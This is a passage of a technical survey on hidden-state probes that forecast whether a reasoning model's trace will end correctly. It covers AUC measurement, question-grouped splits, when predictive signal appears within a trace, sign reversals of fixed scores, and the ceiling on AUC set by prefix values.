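# Predicting from hidden states which reasoning paths will succeed, and why the signal can reverse between midpoint and endpoint

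## Reasoning traces, probes and the AUC

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the working can run to many thousands of words, and the model may abandon one approach for another. The software that runs the model usually picks each word partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same question produce different texts, and often only some of them reach the right answer.

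As the model writes, it also computes large arrays of numbers that never appear in the text. Researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to predict, partway through an attempt, whether its answer will be right. Good predictions would save computation and catch errors early. But a probe can look accurate merely because it detects hard questions, and a score that ranks attempts correctly at the midpoint could in principle rank them in reverse at the end. Both problems concern rankings, so it matters how one measures a ranking and which attempts it includes.

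### Traces, prefixes and hidden states

A *reasoning trace*, or path, is the text a model generates in one attempt at a problem, up to its final answer. A *prefix* is the part of a trace before a chosen cut. Models write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and a cut can fall after any token. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) cut only at the ends of steps of at least 400 tokens. The *prefix value* is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer when it continues from the prefix. Researchers estimate this by letting the model continue from the same point several times.

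The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out a new one. The *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one token position. It holds 2,560 or 4,096 numbers in the two Qwen3 models that Subhnil and colleagues study. To collect hidden states, a researcher runs the model on the question and the trace, without changing its weights, and stores the vectors at the chosen layers and positions. This also works on finished traces, because the vector at token 500 depends only on the text up to that token. Feeding the complete text back through the same model therefore gives, up to rounding, the same vector the model had while it was writing.

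Studies differ in which tokens and layers they use. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, store every token of the reasoning at three late layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split a trace into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, and keep the last layer at the last token of each chunk. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averages over token positions and joins several layers into one vector. It is easy to record the wrong position. Subhnil and colleagues report that for about half of their traces, the position they had stored for the final step was in an earlier step.

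### The probe and its label

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while the model itself stays as it is. The simplest is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

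A sum of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, a sum of 1.4 gives about 0.8, and a sum of −1.4 gives about 0.2. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for examples labeled 1 and low for those labeled 0. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along it. Some researchers use slightly larger classifiers. Zhang and colleagues train a two-layer network, although their search over settings often selected a linear classifier.

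For a forecast of success, the label is whether the final answer is correct. Some correctness probes use other labels. Zhang and colleagues label whether an intermediate answer is correct. Mehrafarin and Konstas use the formula above, but their label records whether transplanting a hidden state into a run of the same question without written reasoning makes that run produce the correct answer.

Final correctness is an imprecise label for a prefix. Subhnil and colleagues label every step of a trace by whether its final answer is correct, which is more or less unavoidable for a prospective probe. A flawless opening is therefore labeled "incorrect" if a mistake 5,000 tokens later makes the final answer wrong. From these labels, the probe can learn what fraction of prefixes with similar hidden states led to correct answers.

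### Counting pairs

The usual measure of a probe is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Many papers call it AUROC, for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals this probability. Suppose a probe gives two correct traces scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrect traces scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each correct trace with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct trace scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

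The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, but the halved scores would be badly wrong if read as probabilities.

Flipping the sign of every score reverses the order of each pair. Only one of the six pairs is now ranked correctly, so the AUC is 0.17. The flipped scores contain the same information as the originals, and a user who knew about the flip could undo it. A score with no information about the order has an AUC near 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards, which is more dangerous than an absent signal because a system that relies on the score will favour the wrong traces.

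In a small sample, an AUC far from 0.5 can arise by chance. With two correct and three incorrect traces, a random ordering gives an AUC of 0.17 or lower one time in five.

Subhnil and colleagues report that two probes given the same hidden states, from the same layers, ranked two kinds of incorrect trace in opposite orders. They compared unrecoverable traces with recoverable ones: a single step had made the first kind unrecoverable, while the model could still have reached the right answer from the second kind at every point checked. In the larger model, a probe trained on final labels scored a random unrecoverable trace above a random recoverable one with probability 0.76. For a probe trained partly on estimated prefix values, the probability was 0.40. The probes differed in their labels and in several other details of training, so the experiment does not isolate what caused the reversal.

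The sign of a score must also be chosen before the test. If a researcher uses the test labels to pick whichever sign gives the higher AUC, the result can't fall below 0.5, which hides a backwards ranking. Song, Li and Liu (2026) rule this out in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* by fixing the sign of each score, along with probes and thresholds, on questions outside the test set.

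### Traces that share a question

Reasoning traces for the same question share its wording, numbers and difficulty. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can score well by identifying the question and predicting the usual outcome for it. All traces for a question therefore have to go into the same fold, one of the parts into which the data is divided for training and testing. Mehrafarin and Konstas divide the data by question into five folds and score each fold with a probe trained on the other four.

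It is hard to predict how much ignoring this rule will change the results. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of questions about scientists, the AUC of one neural-network probe rose by at least 0.13, to 0.904, when questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports inflation of up to 0.03 for financial questions that share source documents. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the grouped and ungrouped results for five models agree to within 0.003. Subhnil and colleagues also tried both splits. When they split by trace, 97.6% of their validation traces shared a problem with a training trace, but the AUC for final correctness changed by less than 0.01. A split can still affect other results when the AUC barely changes. In their smaller model, the difference between the probe's miss rates for the two kinds of failure went from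 0.037 to 0.085, crossing the 0.08 threshold they had set beforehand for calling it an effect.

Splitting by question stops a probe from memorising questions, but it can still learn what hard questions look like in general. This can raise the *pooled AUC*, which compares correct and incorrect traces whether or not they answer the same question. It can't raise the *within-question AUC*, which compares only traces that answer the same question.

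*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the pooled AUC is much higher than the within-question AUC. One question has nine correct answers out of ten, and another has one out of ten. A score gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. Of the 100 pairs of a correct with an incorrect answer, 81 are in the right order, 18 are ties and one is in the wrong order. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.9. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the within-question AUC is 0.5. The score identifies the easier question but doesn't help choose among the answers to either one.

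Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs from the same question, and $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$ is the AUC over pairs from different questions. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.18, but in real data it is often far smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's certainty about its next token (a signal computed from output probabilities, not hidden states) for five models on three benchmarks, and on average 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. Their best-performing score had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but ordered only 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly. In a study with one trace per question, $\lambda$ is zero, so the pooled AUC contains no comparison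 between attempts at the same question.

Bulut also describes a score that is perfectly reversed within questions but still predicts well across them. Each attempt's score is the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same question. If two of four attempts are correct, each correct attempt scores 1/3, because one of the other three succeeded, and each incorrect attempt scores 2/3. Every incorrect attempt outranks every correct one, so the within-question AUC is 0.

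Within-question AUC excludes any question whose traces are all correct or all incorrect, because it has no pairs of correct and incorrect traces to compare. Zhou and colleagues excluded 425 of 1,290 combinations of model and question for this reason. Averaging over questions also gives a different number from averaging over pairs. The certainty score that ordered 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly has a within-question AUC of 0.615 when Zhou and colleagues average over questions instead. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) reports pooled and within-problem AUC side by side where the distinction matters, which seems the right practice, and treats the gap as the part of the pooled figure that comes from ranking problems against each other.

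### What the forecast may use, and when

*Prospective prediction* is a forecast that uses only information available at the time of the decision. Song and colleagues state that, for a prefix, the monitor may use only observations up to that point.

Text meant to stop before the answer can easily include it. Kirin at first cut each trace just before the line announcing the final answer and described the result as strictly pre-answer. An audit of 1,557 responses to logic puzzles then found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so a probe at that point may be checking an answer already in the text. On the mathematics problems, the cut could fall where the reference answer first appeared, which made the end of the text depend on the label the probe was meant to predict. Kirin fixed this by cutting at 48 tokens, chosen without labels as the longest prefix at which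 at least three quarters of the training responses had not yet stated an answer.

To compare forecasts made at different times, researchers evaluate a probe in each *phase* of the trace, such as its start, middle and end. They can train one *frozen probe* and apply it at every phase, or train a new *refitted probe* for each phase. Suppose that correct traces lie on the positive side of $w$ at the midpoint and on the negative side at the end. A frozen probe's AUC might fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Refitted probes could give 0.8 both times, because the second would learn the opposite direction. Only the frozen probe would show a *reversal*, in which a fixed score has an AUC above 0.5 at one phase and below 0.5 at another.

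A frozen probe that only does worse in a new place is harder to interpret. Kirin studied a looped model, which runs the same layers four times on every token, and tested probes from one loop on another. Probes trained on the first loop to rank finished answers were 0.11 to 0.21 less accurate on the fourth than probes trained there. But probes trained on the fourth loop worked nearly as well on the first as the first loop's own probes. Kirin takes this to mean that the direction stayed much the same and that the first loop's signal was too faint to estimate it well. On that interpretation, the drop in accuracy doesn't reflect a change in how the model stores the information.

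"Midpoint" needs care too. It may mean a fixed token count, such as token 1,000, or half of the finished length. Token 1,000 is halfway through a trace of 2,000 tokens and a sixteenth of the way through one of 16,000. A live system can act at a fixed count, but short traces end before a late one: in David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, the sample shrinks from 1,500 prefixes at token 4 to 566 at token 512. Half of the finished length keeps every trace in the sample, and nobody knows where it lies while the model is still writing. It also gives something away, since the length of half a trace reveals the length of the whole, and Kirin notes that long solutions go wrong more often. Song and colleagues evaluate at 5%, 50% and 100% of the trace, so each of their forecasts uses only the prefix, but the place of comparison comes from hindsight. A system could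 try to estimate its position. According to *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes can recover roughly how far along a trace is, less well on longer ones. (In Subhnil and colleagues, "midpoint cutoff" refers to a score threshold of 0.5 and has nothing to do with position.)

### Decisions a forecast could serve

A system could use the forecast to drop a path that seems likely to fail, choose among several paths, stop early once an answer seems settled, or send an answer to a person for review. Choosing among paths involves only traces of the same question, so the within-question AUC is the relevant measure. A reviewer with limited time needs the riskiest answers across all questions. A probe that only detects hard questions can help with that, though a comparator (a predictor that uses no hidden states) may do just as well. Dropping a path and stopping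 early both happen while the model is writing, so they need a prospective score and a threshold, which the AUC does not test.

Even a perfect ranking does not guarantee that a system will choose the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues imagine five answers to one question, four of which give the same wrong result. The correct answer scores 2 and the others score 1 each, so the within-question AUC is 1. If the system adds up the scores for each result and picks the larger total, the wrong result wins by 4 to 2.

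## What probes detect at the start, middle and end of a trace

A forecast saves computation only if it becomes accurate well before the model finishes, and published results differ widely on when that happens. Some researchers predict correctness fairly well before the model starts writing, while others find little predictive signal until the last step. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group predicted, which questions it used and what information it gave the probe.

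### Before the first token and just after it

The earliest possible forecast uses only the question. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B had generated anything. The questions came from three mathematics datasets: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) and Olympiad (competitions). Each model had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per dataset. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe's accuracy ranged from 60% for Llama on AQuA to 76.4% for Llama on Olympiad.

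Both models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the question determines the whole trace, including whether its answer is right. A probe can therefore succeed at this point by recognising the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, even if the model has computed nothing about the solution.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David starts probing four tokens into the reasoning. He tests Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with greedy decoding, on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels. A logistic regression on the last four hidden states reaches an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76% at token 4. The AUC stays around 0.8 until about token 100, and David attributes the later decline to easier questions finishing and leaving the sample. Four tokens are too few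 to contain any mathematics, so the token-4 result is close to another forecast from the question alone. The AUC is also lower within each difficulty group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones.

David limited generation to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces hit that limit before finishing. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, which leaves about 620 failures. If both counts come from the same run and unfinished traces counted as wrong, then most of the "incorrect" traces were cut off by the limit, and the probe at token 4 would mainly be predicting which solutions run long. When David restricted the sample to long traces, the early AUC stayed above 0.84, but this doesn't settle the question because some long traces finish before the limit and others don't.

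By the end of the first written step, a probe can draw on part of the solution. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to predict errors on problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state from the first step gave an AUC of 0.787 on 89 traces (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840). They describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, because the last token of the complete trace gave 0.800 on the same sample. That ratio overstates how well the first step does, since an uninformative score already has an AUC of 0.5. The complete-trace probe for the same model also reached 0.953 on a separate set of 200 problems. Measured from 0.5, the first step achieves 63% of that improvement. The gap is proportionally larger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with 0.686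 after the first step and 0.852 for the complete trace.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the start much less informative in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve grade-school word problems from GSM8K in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker. The state before "Step 1" precedes all the reasoning, and the state before "Step 2" comes at the end of the first step. A logistic regression on these two states had an AUC of 0.61, averaged over layers. Using the difference between them instead gave 0.63, as did adding the state before "Step 3" to the pair.

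### Through the middle

Afzal and colleagues repeated their measurement at every tenth of the trace. For Llama on Olympiad, the accuracy barely changes. It is 76.4% before the first token, 76.5% halfway and 75.9% at the end, and it stays between 73.8% and 76.5% throughout. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so even the dips may be noise. They report no significant gain from later text in two of their six combinations of model and dataset. In those two, hidden states from early in the trace were also more similar to the final ones.

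On AQuA, accuracy instead drops at 10% of the trace, from 60% to 51.5% for Llama and from 64.7% to 54.4% for Mistral, before recovering. The position of the probed token is a likelier reason than lost information, because the model still has access to the whole question at that point. The last token of the prompt plays the same role for every question, whereas the token at 10% may be a digit, a comma or half a word, and its hidden state mostly serves to predict what comes next.

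A probe can avoid depending on one token by summarising all the states so far. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, treat the hidden states at one layer as points along a path. They compress each state to 15 numbers and record the path's average position, spread, first and last points, average velocity, average speed and variation in speed. A logistic regression takes the resulting 77 numbers per prefix as input. The data are 86 MATH-500 questions, half from the easiest level and half from the hardest, with three randomly sampled traces per question.

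At 20% of the response, the AUC is 0.88 for the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 (half a billion parameters), 0.77 for the 1.5B version and 0.88 for the 7B version. At the end it is 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90, so only the 1.5B model's AUC rises much. The AUC is flat partly because the features include the first hidden state at every cut, so later probes still have whatever that state contained about the question. The result doesn't depend on knowing the final length, since a cut at token 64 gives 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84.

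The narrow intervals around these figures understate their uncertainty. For the smallest model at 20%, ten overlapping random splits give 0.88, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.91. When Masoomi and colleagues test every question exactly once on the same traces, they get 0.82, and resampling the questions gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict something nearer, whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. They ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on MATH and tested positions inside each chunk of text that leads up to an answer. Accuracy is about 65% a tenth of the way into the chunk, 69% halfway and 74% at 95%, and it peaks at 79% near the answer. Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first and last tenths. The AUC also rises towards the answer, reaching 0.84 at the end of a chunk. It is more informative than accuracy here,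 because about 77% of the chunks contain a correct answer and a probe that always predicted "correct" would be right that often.

The timing can also differ between models of one family. Yuan and colleagues compared the average error scores of wrong and correct traces at each step. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is widest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, it starts at 0.11 and grows to 0.38. They interpret this as early commitment in the smaller model and a gradual build-up of evidence in the larger one. But the 7B probe is weaker overall, with an AUC of 0.737 on complete traces, and each model had only 100 training problems. Two models are also too few to show whether the difference is related to size.

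### At the end

Sun and colleagues report the sharpest contrast between early and late features. Their late features combine the hidden state just before the final-answer marker with the change since the last step. These features reach an AUC of 0.83 averaged over layers and 0.87 at the best layer, compared with about 0.63 for the early features. The state before the marker alone reaches 0.81. By then the model has finished its working, and on a grade-school problem the last step usually contains the result, so the probe is forecasting only in the sense that the model hasn't yet stated its final answer.

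In the same study, the hidden state moves almost equally far from the first marker to the second in correct and incorrect traces (170.1 and 169.8 units). From the last step to the answer marker, it moves 115.0 units in correct traces and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found a similar pattern at a finer scale. They measured how much the hidden state changes from one token to the next in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, and rescaled every trace to the same length. Correct traces show larger changes than incorrect ones, mostly near the end and across many of the upper layers. Changes between neighbouring layers also differ most near the end, but only at a few depths. They found little difference anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Sun and colleagues did find a late gap,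 so the result seems to depend on the questions and on whether one measures movement over a token or over a whole step.

For timing, Furuya and Tanimura report only differences between averages, which don't show how much individual traces overlap. Their AUCs come from StALT, a score that needs no training. For each token, they measure how far each layer's hidden state has moved since the previous token and average these distances over the layers, giving the most weight to layers that change their input most. StALT is the mean of these averages over the whole trace, so its AUCs can't show when the signal appears. Among reasoning models, its AUC on MATH-500 is between 0.69 and 0.78 for three Qwen3 models, 0.72 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.60 for gpt-oss-20b. For two models not trained for reasoning, it is 0.54 and 0.56.

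The final measurement may also come after the model has given its answer. In Afzal and colleagues, the probe's accuracy for Mistral on AQuA jumps from 67.4% at nine tenths of the trace to 80.2% at the end, where the probe has the complete response. (GPT-4o mini produced the labels for Mistral, and it disagreed with human graders on 9% of Llama's AQuA answers.) A probe at the end is useful for checking finished answers, but it comes too late to shorten the response.

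The table lists the main results by position. Values are AUCs unless marked as accuracies. Cells with three values for Qwen2.5 give results for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models, in that order.

| Position | Study | Model and questions | Traces | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B; AQuA, Cn-k12, Olympiad | 1,000 test traces per model and set | Neural network | Accuracy 60–76% |
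| After 4 tokens | *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; MATH | 1,500, a fifth for testing | Logistic regression | 0.84 |
| After the first step | Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; GSM8K | 1,319 test questions | Logistic regression | 0.61–0.63 (layer average) |
| First step | Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B; MATH-500 | 89 | Logistic regression | 0.787 |
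| 20% of the response | Masoomi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes; MATH-500 | 258 per model | Logistic regression on path features | 0.88, 0.77, 0.88 |
| 50% of the response | Masoomi and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | 0.88, 0.84, 0.88 |
| 50% of the response | Afzal and colleagues | As in the first row | As in the first row | Neural network | Accuracy 60–77% |
| Halfway to the next intermediate answer | Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B; MATH | 491 test traces, 3,380 chunks | Neural network | Accuracy 69% |
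| At an intermediate answer | Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | Neural network | 0.84 |
| Last step | Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B; MATH-500 | 89 | Logistic regression | 0.754 |
| Just before the final answer | Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; GSM8K | 1,319 test questions | Logistic regression | 0.83 (layer average), 0.87 (best layer) |
| Complete response | Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B; MATH-500 | 89; separately 200 | Logistic regression | 0.800; 0.953 |
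| Complete response | Masoomi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, three sizes; MATH-500 | 258 per model | Logistic regression on path features | 0.88, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Complete response | Afzal and colleagues | As in the first row | As in the first row | Neural network | Accuracy 69–80% |
| Average over the response | Furuya and Tanimura | Seven models; MATH-500 | Five runs per model | Untrained score (StALT) | 0.54–0.78 |

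### Why the results disagree about timing

The mix of questions is probably the main reason for the disagreement. David and Masoomi et al. both drew half of their questions from easy levels and half from hard ones, which makes difficulty alone a strong predictor. Scoring every easy question 1 and every hard one 0 would give a pooled AUC of 0.77 at the success rates David reports for Qwen3-8B, and 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80 at those Masoomi et al. report for their three model sizes. Their probe scored 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 at 20% of the response, so for the 1.5B model the difficulty label alone would have done better. GSM8K isn't split into easy and hard extremes, so difficulty helps an early probe less there. An early AUC of 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.84 on a half-easy, half-hard sample could therefore reflect equally good information about the path itself.

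The results also depend on whether the probe's target is an intermediate answer or the final one. Zhang and colleagues find that prediction improves as an answer approaches, but each test trace contains about seven chunks with answers, so this improvement repeats about seven times, and the first chunk may end only a seventh of the way through the trace. Prediction can therefore improve steeply before each intermediate answer even if prediction of the final answer stays flat throughout the trace.

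The traces also differ in length. Responses in Afzal and colleagues average between 255 and 402 tokens, so the midpoint usually falls between tokens 125 and 200. Chunks in Zhang and colleagues average about 615 tokens, which makes a typical trace about 4,000 tokens long. At token 200, their model will often not have reached its first intermediate answer. A result for the middle of a short solution may therefore not apply to a long one, where the model has time to make an error, detect it and start again.

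The choice of features can also make the signal appear late or stay flat. Masoomi and colleagues' path features carry early information forward, while a probe on a single token can lose it, as may have happened at 10% on AQuA. Sun and colleagues' late features include a state that exists only once the working is finished. They also subtracted one early state from another, which removes anything the two states share, including stable information about the question. But that doesn't explain their weak early result, because concatenating the two states did no better.

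### Refitted probes and fixed scores

Most of these comparisons over time can't reveal a reversal because they refit the probe for each stage. David fits a new probe at each prefix length, and Sun and colleagues train separate classifiers on early and late features.

The AUC of a score with a fixed formula can cross 0.5, and Masoomi and colleagues report several such scores as baselines. One comes from LLM-Check, an earlier method for detecting false statements, and uses the model's attention (the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones). With the 0.5B model and a fixed layer, its AUC is 0.59 at 20% of the response, 0.55 at 40%, 0.44 at 60% and 0.42 at the end. All of the intervals include 0.5, so these values don't establish a reversal. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own text, has an AUC that falls from 0.55 at 20% to 0.38 at 80% with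 the 7B model and then returns to 0.55. Only the interval at 80% excludes 0.5.

Unlike these two scores, Chain-of-Embedding uses hidden states, adding up how they change from layer to layer. For the 0.5B model, one version with its published sign has an AUC of 0.33 (interval 0.27 to 0.40) at 20% of the response, so it tends to rank incorrect traces above correct ones. By the end, its AUC is 0.51. For the 7B model, the AUC of this version rises from 0.53 to 0.75 over the same span. Chain-of-Embedding was designed for finished responses, so the early values show how it performs on prefixes, which a live system would have to score.

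### Which results compare traces of the same question

None of the AUCs in the table is a within-question AUC. Afzal et al., David, and Sun et al. have only one greedy trace per question. Furuya and Tanimura generated five runs but averaged their results. Zhang et al. have several chunks per question, some with correct answers and some without, but they pool the chunks from all 491 test problems.

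Masoomi and colleagues sampled three traces per question. For most questions, all three were correct or all three were wrong, and they treat AUCs for individual questions as only descriptive. A question with both outcomes supplies only two correct–incorrect pairs. In a typical test split of about 17 questions, fewer than 20 of at least about 500 pairs would therefore compare two traces for the same question.

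Only Yuan and colleagues ran a direct test within questions. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the error scores of wrong and correct traces on the problems that had both. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 13 to 24 usable problems per model. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.65 to 0.69. For Qwen2.5-14B, *d* was 0.13, or an AUC of about 0.54.

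The scores seem to contain some information about the individual attempt, at least in three of these models, but less than the pooled figures suggest. For Qwen2.5-3B, the pooled AUC on complete traces was 0.953. The within-question test uses the probe for complete traces, so it doesn't show whether a probe at the first step can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the comparison, wrong traces received lower error scores than correct ones (*d* = −0.30). With only 14 usable problems, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.447).

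## How much a partial trace can reveal about its outcome

A probe with an AUC of 0.65 halfway through a trace may be missing most of the information in the hidden states, or it may be close to the best any predictor could do. When a model picks its words partly at random, the same prefix can lead to a right or wrong answer, and nothing in the prefix determines which. The prefix value measures how uncertain the outcome still is, and it limits the AUC any predictor can reach.

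### Measuring the prefix value

Let $Y = 1$ if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_t$ be the question together with the trace up to point $t$. The prefix value is

$$V_t = P(Y = 1 \mid s_t)$$

The probability refers to continuations by the same model under the same sampling settings, so changing the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is) changes its value. The fraction of $K$ sampled continuations that end correctly estimates $V_t$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{V_t(1-V_t)/K}$. When $V_t$ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 continuations, 0.125 with 16 and 0.044 with 128.

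Repeating this at many cuts gives a value curve. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured such curves to find good places to branch a trace during training. It sampled one trace per problem from each of four models on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). It cut each trace at line breaks, kept at most 128 evenly spaced cuts, and sampled 16 continuations from each. A curve can therefore take 2,048 continuations, so the method is useful for research but needs far too much compute for a live system.

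Their example curve, for a 32-billion-parameter model on an AIME problem, has eight jumps of at least 0.25 between neighbouring cuts and a long stretch where every continuation succeeds. Some of the jumps may be noise, because even if the true success rate stayed at 0.5, neighbouring estimates from 16 continuations each would differ by 0.25 or more about a fifth of the time.

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this noise by using 128 continuations per prefix. It calls the same quantity the "potential" and measures it for six models on AIME 2024, using only traces that ended correctly on problems the model sometimes failed. The potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these traces, depending on the model. In many of the others, it dropped sharply when the model followed an approach that didn't work, then recovered.

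For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20% of correct traces had a value near zero until a very late jump. Bachmann and colleagues attribute nearly all such jumps to lucky guesses. Even a perfect predictor would have ranked those traces among the likely failures until the jump.

Interrupting the model and making it answer at once takes less compute. This measures something different from $V_t$, because a model that can't answer yet may still be very likely to reach the correct answer if it continues. The branching experiment keeps the two quantities separate and uses the forced answer only as an approximation to $V_t$.

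They also tested whether hidden states show where the value changes. Each method chose ten cuts per trace, and its error was the distance between the full curve and straight lines joining those ten points. The hidden-state score measured how far each state lay along one direction, fitted on continuations that commit to an answer, retract one or carry on as before. It beat every baseline in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by small margins. On GPQA-Diamond, with the direction fitted on mathematics, the average error was 5.94, compared with 6.04 for the closest baseline.

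Continuations can also show how widely the model's possible answers are spread. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses 16 continuations per prefix to estimate the entropy of the final answer, which is zero when every continuation gives the same answer. Unlike the success rate, this estimate is biased in small samples and tends to be too low, because 16 continuations miss rare answers.

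### One label is one draw

Most correctness probes are trained on the final result of a single trace, which amounts to estimating $V_t$ with $K = 1$. A prefix with value 0.6 has a 60% chance of being labeled "correct". Copying that label to every step of the trace adds training examples, but they all share the same sampled outcome.

Subhnil and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a standard training loss, the best a probe can learn from such labels is the average of $Y$ over all prefixes with the same hidden states. This average equals $V_t$ only if the recorded states keep all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome. A probe that reads two layers at one token per step may well lose some of that information, and they did not test whether their probe does.

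The prefix and the model's weights completely determine the hidden states, so no hidden-state probe can predict the outcome better than an ideal reader of the text who also knows the model. Hidden states are still useful in practice because a simple classifier may find information in them that would be very hard to work out from the text.

### The ceiling on the AUC

Suppose half of all prefixes have value 0.6 and half have value 0.4, and a predictor reads these values perfectly. Of the traces that end correctly, 60% come from the higher group. Of those that end incorrectly, 40% do. Now draw one correct and one incorrect trace at random:

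- With probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the correct trace has the higher value.
- With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the incorrect trace has the higher value.
- With probability 0.48, the two values are equal, which counts as half.

The AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. No other score can have a higher AUC on average, although one may by luck in a small sample.

The same reasoning works for any mix of values. Take two random prefixes with values $V$ and $V'$. The first succeeds and the second fails with probability $V(1-V')$, and the opposite happens with probability $V'(1-V)$. Ranking the higher value first is therefore right more often than wrong, by a margin of $|V-V'|$. Averaging over all pairs gives

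$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{E\,|V - V'|}{4p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the overall success rate and $E$ denotes the average over pairs. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 0.83. If half are 0.9 and half are 0.1, it is 0.90.

For attempts at a single question, the formula uses only the values of that question's prefixes. Before the first token, all attempts share the same prefix and so the same value, which makes the within-question ceiling exactly 0.5. The pooled ceiling can already be high then if some questions are much easier than others. Attempts at the same question can be ranked better than chance only after they diverge in ways that affect their probability of success.

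Under greedy decoding, every prefix value is 0 or 1, so the ceiling is 1 from the start. Randomness in the continuation therefore can't explain the modest early results that Afzal et al. and Sun et al. obtained with greedy traces.

### Why the ceiling cannot fall

A longer prefix of a trace contains every shorter one, so a predictor at the end can ignore the second half and compute any score it could have computed at the midpoint. On a fixed set of traces, the best achievable AUC is therefore at least as high at the end as at the midpoint.

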